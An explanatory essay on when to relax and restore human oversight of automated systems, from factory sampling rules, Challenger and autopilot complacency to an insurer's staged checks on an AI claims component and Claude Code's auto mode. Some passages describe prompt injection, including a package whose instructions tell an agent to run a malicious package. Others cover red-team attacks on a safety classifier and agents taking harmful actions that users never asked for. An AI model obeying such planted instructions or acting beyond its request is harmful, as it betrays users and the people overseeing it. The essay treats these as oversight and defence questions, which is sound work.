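Instron's *Acceptance Sampling* explains how a supplier qualifies for reduced inspection. If the sampling plan permits two or more defects, each batch that would also have passed a slightly stricter limit adds three points to a score. If the plan permits one defect or none, each accepted batch adds two. A batch that doesn't qualify resets the score to zero. The supplier needs 30 points, which takes 10 qualifying batches in a row under the first kind of plan and 15 under the second. Production also has to be steady, and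 the authority in charge has to agree.

A supplier can lose reduced inspection much faster than it gained it. According to SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*, a single rejected batch brings back normal inspection. Two rejections in five or fewer consecutive batches lead to tightened inspection, and the supplier then needs five accepted batches in a row to return to normal. If five batches fail under tightened inspection, inspectors stop accepting the supplier's goods on the basis of samples.

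The latest edition of ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) describes stricter inspection as automatic protection for the customer and lighter inspection as an incentive that the responsible authority may choose to offer. This works well when a false alarm does little harm. Returning to normal inspection means checking more items for a while, so a factory can reasonably do it after one bad batch that might have been bad luck. Withdrawing an airline's ETOPS approval could shut down its ocean routes, so the FAA's decision to investigate first is understandable. But an investigation gives the organization more chances to explain a warning away.

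The 2026 edition also allows some randomly chosen batches from qualified suppliers to be accepted without inspection. Its rules assume a continuing series of batches from one supplier using one process, so an insurer borrowing them should treat a new model version as a new process. The rules can extend beyond manufactured goods, since ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (1999) lists records and administrative procedures among the things inspectors can sample.

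However, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Lot Sampling* (2024) describes sampling as unsuitable where no risk is acceptable, because some defects will always fall outside the sample. It adds that checking every item is seldom completely accurate either, since inspectors get tired or careless, and advises rechecking a sample of their work.

### Watching new medicines for a fixed time

The European Union puts certain medicines, including those with new active substances, under additional monitoring. Their leaflets carry an inverted black triangle to encourage patients and doctors to report suspected side effects. The monitoring normally lasts five years, but regulators can extend it.

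American data suggest that a five-year watch is short. Downing and colleagues (2017), as reported by Fricker for the cancer news site ecancer, followed 222 medicines that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. By February 2017, there had been 123 safety events, comprising 3 withdrawals, 61 prominent "boxed" warnings and 59 safety communications. The median time from approval to a medicine's first event was 4.2 years, so a five-year watch would have missed somewhat less than half of the first events. The true median is probably longer, because the study followed the newest medicines for only about six or seven years.

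The comparison is inexact because Downing and colleagues dated each event by when the FDA acted, and doctors may have noticed the problem much earlier. Closer monitoring might also have brought some events forward. Doctors can still report side effects after the triangle disappears, so late problems may still be noticed. A much longer period would not suit every medicine, since only about 31 percent had a safety event within ten years.

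The larger problem is that the period, like any time limit, can end before many patients have taken the medicine. ETOPS counts hours of use instead, and the triangle would be more informative if its removal also depended on the number of patients. An insurer that planned to end its checks after six months would have the same problem if its component handled only 500 claims in that time instead of 60,000.

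### Why to set the conditions before the first warning

The space shuttle shows the risk of deciding what a warning means only after it arrives. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the sections of the shuttle's booster rockets. The designers had not expected hot gas to damage them, but on the second flight, in 1981, it eroded one. Engineers calculated that a ring could lose more rubber than that and still seal, and the shuttle kept flying. Erosion recurred on later flights, and every safe landing made it seem more acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this *normalization of deviance*, the process by which an organization comes to accept warning signs because earlier ones did no harm.

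In July 1985, after worse damage, NASA placed a formal constraint on launches because of the rings, then waived it for every flight that followed. The evening before Challenger's last launch, with freezing weather forecast, engineers at the boosters' manufacturer advised against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the temperature of the coldest launch so far. NASA had no rule about the temperature of the joints. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that the engineers were proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it. The manufacturer's managers withdrew the advice. The next morning a joint leaked, and all seven people on board died.

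If NASA had set a minimum joint temperature before the programme began, the engineers would not have had to argue for one overnight against a launch schedule. People who choose a limit after a warning know what they stand to lose, so they are tempted to choose one that lets them continue. Written conditions can still be waived, as NASA's constraint was, so someone who is not under pressure to continue has to decide on exceptions.

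ETOPS and the shuttle programme both accepted new risks after good experience. The first counts as sensible relaxation and the second as deviance mainly because of how they treated failures that did no harm. An airline must investigate a shutdown even if the aircraft lands safely on its other engine. NASA's engineers investigated the damaged rings too, but their managers treated a safe return as evidence that the damage was tolerable. Some oddities in complicated machines are harmless, and an organization that stopped for all of them would get little done, so it should decide in advance which ones require it to stop.

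*The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes at length an essay in which the security researcher Johann Rehberger applies Vaughan's idea to AI. Rehberger argues that companies treat the output of AI models as reliable although the models don't consistently follow instructions. The danger is greatest when an attacker is involved, for example through *prompt injection* (hiding instructions in material that a model reads). Yet more and more systems let such output trigger consequential actions. Because things usually go well, companies lower their guard or stop having people check. Rehberger says they confuse "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

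The parallel with Challenger is imperfect because the shuttle came back with damaged rings that engineers could examine, while an AI agent that nobody has attacked yet may show no damage. This makes Rehberger's warning more serious, since an organization may have no near misses to learn from unless it attacks its own system. If testers get an agent to do something harmful, the organization can treat that as a condition for restoring scrutiny, without waiting for a criminal to do the same.

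### A staged plan for the claims component

The insurer could reduce its checks in the following stages. Staff choose a random sample of claims after the component has decided them, and judge each claim before seeing the component's answer.

| Claims checked each month | Staff time | Condition for moving to fewer checks | Condition for returning to more checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | About 830 hours | At most four serious mistakes in a month's 10,000 claims, plus the fraud tests and payment limits | None needed |
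| 2,000 (20%) | About 170 hours | At most four serious mistakes in five months | Six or more serious mistakes in a month restore checks on all claims |
| 200 (2%) | About 17 hours | None | One serious mistake restores the 20% sample, and staff immediately check another 1,800 of that month's claims; six or more mistakes among the 2,000 restore checks on all claims |

Five months at 20 percent provide another 10,000 checked claims, so the component must pass the same test twice before it reaches the last stage. If its results are not good enough to advance or bad enough to go back, it stays at 20 percent.

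Once staff check only a sample, they no longer prevent most mistakes. If the component gets 1 claim in 1,000 seriously wrong, it makes ten such mistakes a month. Eight of them will go out when staff check 20 percent of claims, and nearly all ten when they check 2 percent. Staff check the sample mainly to find out whether the component has become worse.

Suppose a component's rate of serious mistakes rises from 1 to 5 in 1,000, or fifty a month. At the 20 percent stage, staff would expect to find ten a month instead of two. The six-mistake condition would then have about a 93 percent chance of restoring full checks after the first month. If the rate had stayed at 1 in 1,000, the condition would be met in less than 2 percent of months.

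At the 2 percent stage, staff would expect to find one mistake instead of 0.2. The chance of finding at least one would be 63 percent, compared with 18 percent if nothing had changed. The insurer would therefore have a 37 percent chance of finding no mistakes in the sample while about 49 wrong payments went out that month, and a 5 percent chance of missing the problem three months in a row.

One mistake in 200 claims is the same rate as 5 in 1,000, but it could easily be bad luck, like the single shutdown in the fleet of ten aircraft. So the plan is to check a larger sample instead of restoring every check at once. Checking the extra 1,800 claims takes 150 hours, or about a week's work for the five checkers, and provides much better evidence than waiting for the next small sample.

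The plan also lets more accurate components go longer with few checks. At the 2 percent stage, a component that gets 1 claim in 1,000 wrong would return to the larger sample after about five and a half months on average. One that gets 1 in 10,000 wrong would return about once in four years.

The first reduction saves about 670 hours a month and the second only 150. With a $2,000 cap, forty extra wrong payments could cost up to $80,000 a month, so the insurer might sensibly keep checking 20 percent of claims until the component has a long record. But if the component gets only 1 claim in 10,000 wrong, staff checking 2,000 a month would find one serious mistake about every five months, and continuing those checks for years would probably waste their time.

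Some problems need faster or more specific conditions:

- **Changes to the component.** A new model version, tool or permission restores full checks unless the insurer has already classified the change as trivial.
- **Successful attacks.** If a fraudster or a tester finds a way to make the component approve false claims, full checks return immediately.
- **Unusual totals.** If payments reach the monthly limit, the component stops paying until someone has found out why.
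- **Missed samples.** If staff do not finish a month's sample, the insurer returns to the previous stage, because otherwise the checks could lapse without anyone deciding to end them.

Staff should check part of the sample every day. If a flaw caused 120 wrong payments in one day, a 2 percent sample would have a 91 percent chance of including at least one, but if staff didn't find it until the end of the month, they would be too late to stop the rest. Small groups need larger samples. If 200 claims a month come from customers with an unusual type of policy, 2 percent is only four claims, and staff would learn very little from them about how the component handles that group.

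The insurer also has to keep enough trained checkers to restore full checks if its conditions for doing so are met. It could move them to other jobs and call them back to checking. Otherwise, it could lower the component's payment cap, so that it pays fewer claims automatically, and accept that customers will wait longer for the rest.

### What the Singapore Consensus leaves open

Relaxing human approval requirements as an AI agent proves reliable now has broad support. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) endorse the idea in a companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They reason that people can't approve every action once agents carry out long, complicated tasks. They recommend that people instead make decisions at defined points, depending on how risky and reversible an action is, and say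 that approval requirements "can be relaxed" if an agent demonstrates reliability. In their view, developers should adjust an agent's level of autonomy using data about its performance instead of fixing it permanently.

The companion report also covers the return of scrutiny. It recommends that organizations deploying agents decide when to expand or restrict an agent's autonomy, set thresholds for intervening, and monitor agents without depending on what they report about themselves. One of its examples is an Amazon Web Services framework in which systems automatically reduce their own autonomy after a security event. This resembles the automatic switch in factory sampling.

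But the recommendations don't specify how many tasks an agent must complete, how few mistakes it may make or how long its good record must last. Nor do they specify which results should restore approval requirements, or how quickly. Leaving out the numbers is defensible, because no single number could suit both an agent that sorts email and one that moves money. But Bengio and colleagues could have recommended that every organization write down its own limits before relaxing oversight. The ETOPS rules are useful partly because an airline knows which events count, what rate is too high and how many days it has to report them.

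Developers are supposed to use performance data to decide when to relax approval, while the organizations using the agents choose how to oversee them. This division of work also leaves a gap, because a developer may have records from thousands of customers but none from a business like the insurer's. The developer's data could justify starting with a smaller trial, but the insurer would still need to count mistakes on its own claims before moving from one stage to the next.

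## Checking that people can still step in: autopilot and AI agents

The insurer's staged plan relies on staff to notice mistakes in a sample and to take work back from the component if its performance declines. They may fail at both, because people who rarely have to step in get worse at it. Aviation has the longest experience of this problem. Over the past century, airlines have automated more and more of the flying while keeping pilots aboard to take over.

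### From Sperry to the two-pilot cockpit

In June 1914 the American inventor Lawrence Sperry flew past the judges of an air safety competition near Paris with his hands in the air while his mechanic stood on a wing. Gyroscopes sensed when the aircraft tilted and moved its controls to level it. The flight proved that a machine could keep an aircraft steady for a few minutes, but not how often it would fail. That uncertainty was acceptable because a pilot sat at the controls and could take over at once. Autopilots then spread as a way to relieve pilots on long flights, and the pilots remained responsible for everything else.

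Automatic landing needed stronger evidence, because a fault close to the ground leaves almost no time to correct it. British researchers worked on it after the Second World War because fog often closed the country's airports. They aimed for no more than one fatal accident in 10 million landings, about a tenth of the rate for pilots at the time. By the rule of three, demonstrating that directly would have taken 30 million landings without a fatal accident, so the researchers relied on engineering analysis and measurements from test landings. The Trident airliner had three automatic channels whose outputs were compared, so that if one failed and disagreed with the other two, it was disconnected. In 1965, a Trident made the first automatic touchdown on a passenger flight. Airlines used the system in good visibility before regulators let them rely on it in thick fog.

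Pilots still watched each approach and could abandon it. They could not have landed by hand in the thickest fog, but they didn't need to, because climbing away was much easier and just as safe.

The next change removed the flight engineer, who managed the engines, fuel and electrical systems on large airliners. Until 1965, American rules required one on any airliner above 80,000 pounds. After that, the FAA judged each design by its crew's workload. Pilots' unions objected when manufacturers designed larger jets for two people, and in 1981 a presidential task force examined the accident records. It found no sign that a third crew member made flights safer, and accepted the two-pilot designs. The comparison between two- and three-person crews was imperfect because the jets that already flew with two pilots were mostly smaller and made shorter trips. But automatic systems had taken over much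 of the engineer's work, and each flight still had two pilots who could check each other.

### Why people miss failures

At every step, the people who remained had less to do. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problems this can cause in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". Designers automate the work they understand and leave people the rest, plus the job of watching the machine. But people are bad at watching for something that hardly ever happens, and they lose skills they don't use. Making a machine more reliable can therefore leave its operator less able to cope when the machine fails.

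*Automation complacency* is weaker human monitoring of a system that has rarely failed. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) reports a test for it with 24 adults on a simple flight simulator. Each participant kept a target centred with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks while software monitored four gauges. The gauges malfunctioned 16 times every ten minutes. For half the participants, the software always caught the same number of these malfunctions, either 14 or 9. For the other half, the number alternated between 14 and 9 every ten minutes. The researchers told all the participants that the software was imperfect and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

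After 40 minutes, people with the changeable software were catching more than 80 percent of the malfunctions it missed. People with the consistent software caught far fewer throughout. Surprisingly, it made no difference whether their software consistently caught 14 malfunctions or only nine. In the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the software off. The consistent-software group improved but did not catch up with the other group.

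A fuller account in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) adds that people caught failures very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task. Complacency therefore seems to come from having other work to do alongside a machine that behaves predictably, which is roughly the situation in most office jobs that involve AI. The participants were not professional pilots, and even the better software missed one malfunction in eight. The claims component might get only one claim in 1,000 wrong, so its checkers would have even less reason to expect a mistake.

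### Which skills fade

Noticing a failure does little good if the person can no longer do the work. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average. They flew arrivals, approaches and abandoned landings with different amounts of automation, beside a copilot who carried out routine requests but had been told not to point out problems.

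The pilots had mostly kept their ability to read the instruments and handle the controls, even though only two of them ever practised with the autopilot off and without the flight director, a display that shows pilots how to move the controls. They struggled more when things happened quickly. After abandoning a landing, they missed 12 of 32 speed targets without the flight director and 2 of 32 with it.

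The pilots had more serious trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognizing a failed instrument. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, they missed 5 of 32 assigned altitudes by more than 300 feet, and those five misses averaged almost 4,700 feet. None of them had been practising this kind of navigation.

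About every two minutes, the researchers also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, the pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent when they flew without the autopilot or flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more under automation tended to do worse on the thinking tasks.

Casner and colleagues had no earlier test results for the same pilots, so they could not measure how much skill each one had lost. But their results match a 1971 study in which pilots who stopped flying for four months kept most of their skill with the controls but lost much of their grasp of procedures. So if an organization lets staff practise only the routine motions of a job, they may be practising what they would have remembered anyway.

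The crash of Air France flight 447 shows how badly things can go when pilots take over from an autopilot. On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people aboard. The captain was resting, and two copilots were in the cockpit. Ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, the readings disagreed, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft could still fly normally, and the pilots mainly had to keep it level with steady power. Instead, the copilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift.

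The airspeed readings recovered within about a minute. A stall warning sounded repeatedly, but neither copilot recognized the stall. The captain returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and could not work out what was happening in time. Less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, the aircraft hit the Atlantic, killing everyone aboard.

French investigators found that the copilots had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to deal with unreliable airspeed there, so they may have lacked the necessary skills from the start rather than lost them to automation. The stall warning was also confusing because it stopped when the measured speed fell very low and started again when the pilot lowered the nose, so the right action seemed to make things worse. Having a second pilot in the cockpit did not save the flight. Other crews had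 met similar icing and kept control, but the airline was relying on its pilots to handle a sudden autopilot disconnection at cruising height without having tested whether they could.

### One pilot at the controls

Aircraft manufacturers now want to let one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, had Dutch and German aerospace centres study whether this could be as safe as having two pilots in the cockpit. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) brings together the results. In the simulator, one pilot was away for two and a half hours, including time to wake up and hear a briefing. Current European guidance lets a pilot nap in the cockpit for at most 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to recover before taking control.

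The researchers examined situations such as an engine failure, a fire, a fuel leak and a sick passenger. For each one, they asked what the second pilot contributes and whether equipment or procedures could replace that contribution. They drew on interviews with manufacturers, a large survey of pilots, earlier research and experiments in two flight simulators.

Pilots flying alone mostly found their workload comfortable in normal conditions, and crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted solo period as they did otherwise. But the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire started, so the experiment did not test the hardest case, a fire that starts while one pilot is alone. In 80 percent of the crews, pilots reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several thought they had briefly fallen asleep. One pilot handling a medical emergency alone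 made a mistake in choosing a diversion airport and corrected it only after the other pilot returned.

The main difficulties were in replacing four things a second pilot does.

| What the second pilot does | Possible substitute | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Notices that the other pilot is ill or drowsy, after about 90 seconds on average in one simulator study | Cameras, eye trackers, a device the pilot must respond to regularly, or visits from cabin crew | No single instrument detects every kind of incapacitation; cabin crew may come too late, and cargo flights may have none |
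| Helps immediately | Waking the resting pilot | Grogginess can last up to 35 minutes, and in an emergency pilots are unlikely to wait for it to pass |
| Checks decisions | Software, or the lone pilot checking their own work | Software can check only some predictable tasks, and people easily miss their own mistakes |
| Covers a toilet break | Waking the resting pilot | The need may not wait until the other pilot has recovered |

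A sudden loss of cabin pressure could be even harder to manage. At 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot would have 15 to 30 seconds to wake up, understand what had happened and put on an oxygen mask.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated", which is a weaker claim than saying the idea is dangerous. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of some planned equipment, so nobody could estimate how much it would help. But the proposal would remove a safeguard that already worked, so it was reasonable to expect its proponents to show that something else would do the same job.

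American records from 1980 to 1989 show how much that safeguard can matter. On charter and similar flights, 32 pilots became incapacitated and 32 people died, all on flights with a single pilot (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025, *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*). In all 51 cases on scheduled airlines, the other pilot landed safely. The manufacturers' plan is probably less dangerous than these figures suggest, because a sleeping colleague would be better than none.

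The same report shows that the reassuring rate of sudden medical incapacitation, about once in 20 million flight hours, leaves out most of the problem. Pilots who answered the survey had noticed a colleague become subtly impaired about twice in every 1,000 hours. This figure is rough because it relies on memory and probably includes tiredness. It still suggests that the second pilot most often helps by noticing when a colleague is not quite alert, which is also the hardest thing for machines to detect.

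EASA responded by concentrating on developing new cockpit equipment and using it in flights that still have two pilots. It will consider smaller crews only if data from those flights show that the equipment improves safety. Three international federations, of pilots (IFALPA), transport workers (ITF) and air traffic controllers (IFATCA), oppose smaller crews altogether. Their *Extended Minimum Crew Operations* argues that the idea exists to save money and that new pilots would spend less time learning beside experienced ones. Their members' jobs are at stake, as are the manufacturers' sales, but the point about training is a good one, because people who join after a task has been automated may never learn to do it without the machine.

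### What people do when an AI agent asks permission

AI agents, which use tools to act on their own, raise the same problem across far more decisions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. It originally required approval for each action by default, but users could turn on full automatic approval and interrupt only when they wanted to.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that in late 2025 and early 2026, new users let Claude run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent among users who had completed around 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5 percent of turns to about 9 percent, where a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

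Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users check actions one by one, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, people are learning where to direct their attention. But the figures could also mean that people are paying less attention overall. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users let more than 90 percent of turns pass without intervening.

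Users can interrupt more often without monitoring more carefully. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, but 17 percent came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some came because the user already had enough help. Experienced users may also set longer tasks, which would give them more chances to interrupt each turn. A drop in interventions is not necessarily a bad sign either. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

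To tell the two readings apart, Anthropic would need to know what share of the agent's harmful mistakes each group caught, and how quickly. If experienced users direct their attention better, they should interrupt mostly around risky actions and catch at least as large a share of harmful mistakes as new users. If they have become careless, they should miss a larger share even though they interrupt more often. Following the same people over time would also help, since those who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start.

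### Whether overseeing AI makes people worse at it

A study of colonoscopy suggests that using AI could also weaken the skills people need when working without it. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four centres in Poland that had started using an AI system to point out possible growths during the procedure. They compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the system was introduced. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of patients before and 22.4 percent after.

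A fall that large would matter to patients if loss of skill caused it, but the study can't show whether it did. It was observational and had no comparison group of similar centres that never introduced AI. Patients may have differed between the two periods, and doctors' reasons for using AI with some patients and not others may have changed. Critics also pointed out that the centres were doing many more colonoscopies in the second period, so tiredness may have contributed. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months and then test them all without it.

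In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) think the evidence already justifies changing how companies build and use agents. They argue that overseeing an agent wears down the abilities that oversight requires. Users have to follow long plans, rapid actions and dense explanations while doing their own work. They get tired of approving things, start to rely on signs such as fluent writing, and have fewer chances to practise judgement. Novices may never develop that judgement.

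They also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies often use people's approval to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training could favour agents that present confident, oversimplified plans, which would make the next round of approvals even less careful. This could happen without anyone intending it, but it remains a hypothesis.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that evaluating search results is different from authorizing a series of actions while an agent is still working. They also doubt that better logs and explanations will be enough, because people rarely read them closely and may trust an agent more just because it provides explanations. Others expect better-aligned AI to make oversight unnecessary, but Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has yet shown this and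 that current rules still require oversight.

Their warning about approval fatigue is well supported, and a later experiment by Anthropic confirmed it. The evidence for lasting loss of skill is weaker. It rests partly on people's own reports of feeling detached from their work and on a study of brain activity during essay writing, which is very different from supervising an agent. But an organization that relies on people to take over can test its own staff without waiting for researchers to settle the general question.

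### Replacing routine approvals with automated checks

If people approve almost everything, an automated check may protect them better than permission requests do. Anthropic made this argument in August 2026, when it announced that "auto mode" would become the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans. In this mode, a classifier, an AI system that sorts actions into safe and dangerous ones, reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users had been approving 97 percent of permission requests, but they rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude proposed.

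For the main experiment, an outside firm recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, the firm replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

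Adding the human check to the automated one would have helped very little. Auto mode missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. Together, the two checks would have caught 89.6 percent, about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone, and a person would have had to stay attentive throughout every session.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and the true figure for careful professionals may be higher. Anthropic also sells the product and benefits if people let it run for longer. Even so, careless testers alone probably don't explain a gap this large. The gap supports the view that people become less careful when they approve actions one by one. It doesn't settle the question about experienced users, because nobody tested how well people catch mistakes when they watch an agent and interrupt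 it.

Evidence from real use points the same way but is harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

Anthropic also paid an outside company to test auto mode against prompt injection, and none of 720 attacks on each of three Claude models succeeded. The 720 attacks were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each, so the rule of three puts the success rate for a new scenario of the same kind below about 4 percent, rather than the 0.4 percent it would give for 720 independent attacks. Real attackers will also look for scenarios the testers did not think of.

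In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that automated checks are better than constant requests for approval. But he notes that 11 percent of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wants more independent confirmation. He gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to run a second, malicious package as if this were an ordinary step in testing. As protection, he prefers keeping agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

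This is a good reason to combine automated checks with strict limits on access, but not to return to approving every action, since people would probably miss that attack too. Auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. This at least alerts the user to a problem, but if the user then approves requests as casually as the testers did, manual approval is a weaker check than the automated one it replaces. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which seems right as long as such reviews are rare enough for people to take them seriously.

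### Tests an organization can run

An organization should test the kind of intervention it relies on. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between taking over when a system fails, detecting its mistakes, and working with it well enough that person and system do better together than either would alone. The insurer needs its staff to do the first two. Someone outside the claims team should run the tests so that the team doesn't assess its own work.

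**Planted errors** show how many mistakes people catch. Over several months, the insurer could add 60 claims with known faults, such as altered receipts, to the ones its staff check, and make sure the payment system never pays them. If staff catch 48, or 80 percent, their true rate could be anywhere between about 68 and 88 percent because the sample is small, but even a rough figure is useful.

It also corrects the evidence about the component. The insurer's test, which allows at most four serious mistakes in 10,000 claims, assumes that staff catch every one. If they catch only 80 percent, a component that makes serious mistakes at the limit of 1 in 1,000 claims would pass about 10 percent of the time instead of 3 percent. Lowering the number allowed from four to three would reduce that to about 4 percent.

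The planted errors need to resemble real ones, including the difficult ones, or staff will seem better at catching errors than they are. Staff will also see planted errors much more often than real ones, which may keep them more alert. That alertness is useful as a safeguard, but it makes the test a weaker measure of how staff would perform without planted errors.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed errors to decide when someone needs a break, a different task or more training. They also recommend watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. The reviewer could have become more skilled or less careful, and planted errors can show which. But they warn that employers could turn this monitoring into surveillance, and that people may learn to do well on whatever their employer measures. The insurer should therefore use the results to fix the process before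 using them to judge individuals.

**Timed takeovers** show whether people can do the work when the component stops. The insurer could switch it off on an ordinary day without warning the claims team. Ten thousand claims a month is about 480 each working day. If deciding a claim from scratch takes a person 15 minutes, compared with five to check one, the five checkers can handle 160 a day, and the backlog grows by 320 claims a day. A team large enough to restore the checks would therefore be far too small to replace the component. The insurer would have to train more people, pay for outside help or accept delays.

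The insurer should compare how long staff need to take over with how long they have before the harm becomes irreversible. The crew of Air France 447 had less than five minutes. An insurer can give itself much longer by holding each payment for a day. Where people can't react quickly enough, the system needs an automatic response that is simpler than the full task, such as climbing away from a foggy runway instead of landing. For the insurer, that could mean pausing payments until staff understand the problem. The test should include that pause and sometimes take place at night or when the most experienced person is on holiday.

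**Practice without the tool** keeps people able to judge its work. The insurer's plan already provides some, because staff decide each sampled claim before seeing the component's answer. But when they check only 200 claims a month, each of the five decides 40, nearly all routine. Like the pilots in the simulator, they could stay good at familiar tasks but lose the ability to work out what has gone wrong. They should also practise on difficult old claims and on staged failures, such as a policy database that returns outdated information.

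To know whether skills are fading, the insurer has to test staff on difficult claims before the component arrives, then on comparable claims every few months. New employees have no earlier skill to preserve, so they need to spend time deciding claims unaided before they check the component's work. This takes time away from other work, so staff should practise only the skills they would need to take over from the component.

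If staff keep failing a test even after training and changes to their workload, the insurer should stop counting them as a safeguard. It could add a stronger automated check, lower the payment cap or delay payments, and then test that arrangement too. Until one of these measures works, the component should not handle claims that depend on a person stepping in.

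## Comparing predictions with outcomes after approval: credit scoring

Even after the claims component passes its tests and the insurer's staff show they can step in, it can become less accurate without anyone altering it, because the people and conditions around it change. *Performance drift* is a change over time in how often a component is right, whereas capability drift is a change in what it can do. Lenders have faced performance drift since they began using statistical models to decide who gets credit. Their worst failure came after the models had become routine, and people's trust in them was part of the cause.

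### What a credit score predicts

A credit score ranks borrowers by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on their debts. The best-known American one, the FICO score, runs from 300 to 850, and a higher score means a lower chance of becoming at least 90 days late on a debt within the next two years.

To build a scorecard, a lender labels old accounts good or bad according to how the borrower repaid. It divides each characteristic, such as length of credit history, into bands and compares how often borrowers in each band turned out bad. It then gives each band a weight, usually by logistic regression, which finds the weights that make the outcomes in the old accounts most likely. If X stands for a borrower's characteristics and β for the weights, the estimated probability of default is exp(Xβ) / (1 + exp(Xβ)). The lender converts the weights into points, tests the scorecard on accounts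 it had held back, and chooses the lowest score it will accept.

On a typical credit score scale, every 20-point increase doubles the odds of repayment. If 30 borrowers repay for each one who defaults at 600 points, 60 repay for each default at 620 and 120 at 640. The expected default rates are about 3.2, 1.6 and 0.8 percent.

A scorecard can rank borrowers correctly and still get the number of defaults badly wrong. If the odds of repayment at 600 points fell from 30:1 to 10:1, and the odds at every other score fell in proportion, a borrower with 620 points would still be safer than one with 600, but defaults would almost triple. A lender that only wants to pick the safer half of its applicants could still use the scorecard, but one that had set its interest rates by the old odds could go bankrupt.

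### From novelty to routine

The engineer Bill Fair and the mathematician Earl Isaac founded the company behind the FICO score in 1956. Two years later they wrote to 50 large American lenders offering to build them scorecards, and only one replied. Loan officers relied mostly on interviews, references and their own experience. Scoring spread as credit cards brought in more applications than officers could read. It remained controversial. In 1982 the marketing scholar Noel Capon complained of "brute force empiricism", because scorecards used whatever correlated with repayment, with no explanation of why it did.

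Human judgement had its own problems, since many lenders refused to give married women credit in their own names. According to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule from the US consumer finance regulator, Congress banned credit discrimination by sex or marital status in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. In 1976 it added race, colour, religion, national origin and age, and protected people who receive public assistance or exercise their rights under consumer credit law. The Federal Reserve wrote the detailed rules, known as Regulation B.

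The ban on age discrimination was awkward for lenders whose scorecards used age to predict repayment. Congress let them continue if the system was "empirically derived" and "demonstrably and statistically sound", and if applicants aged 62 or over did not lose points for their age. Under Regulation B, a system passes this test if it meets four conditions:

1. It comes from comparing creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants who applied within a reasonably recent period.
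2. Its purpose is to judge creditworthiness in the lender's legitimate business interests.
3. The developer built and validated it by accepted statistical methods.
4. The lender revalidates it periodically and adjusts it when necessary to keep it predictive.

The official commentary on the fourth condition does not specify how often a lender must revalidate its system. It suggests looking at the share of late payers in each range of scores, or checking whether recent applicants still resemble those in the original sample. These checks are sensible for any model, but the test only determines whether a lender may use age as a predictive factor. A lender whose system fails can keep using it with tighter limits on how it considers age. Passing therefore does not certify that a system is safe, and a lender that leaves age out has no duty under this test to revalidate.

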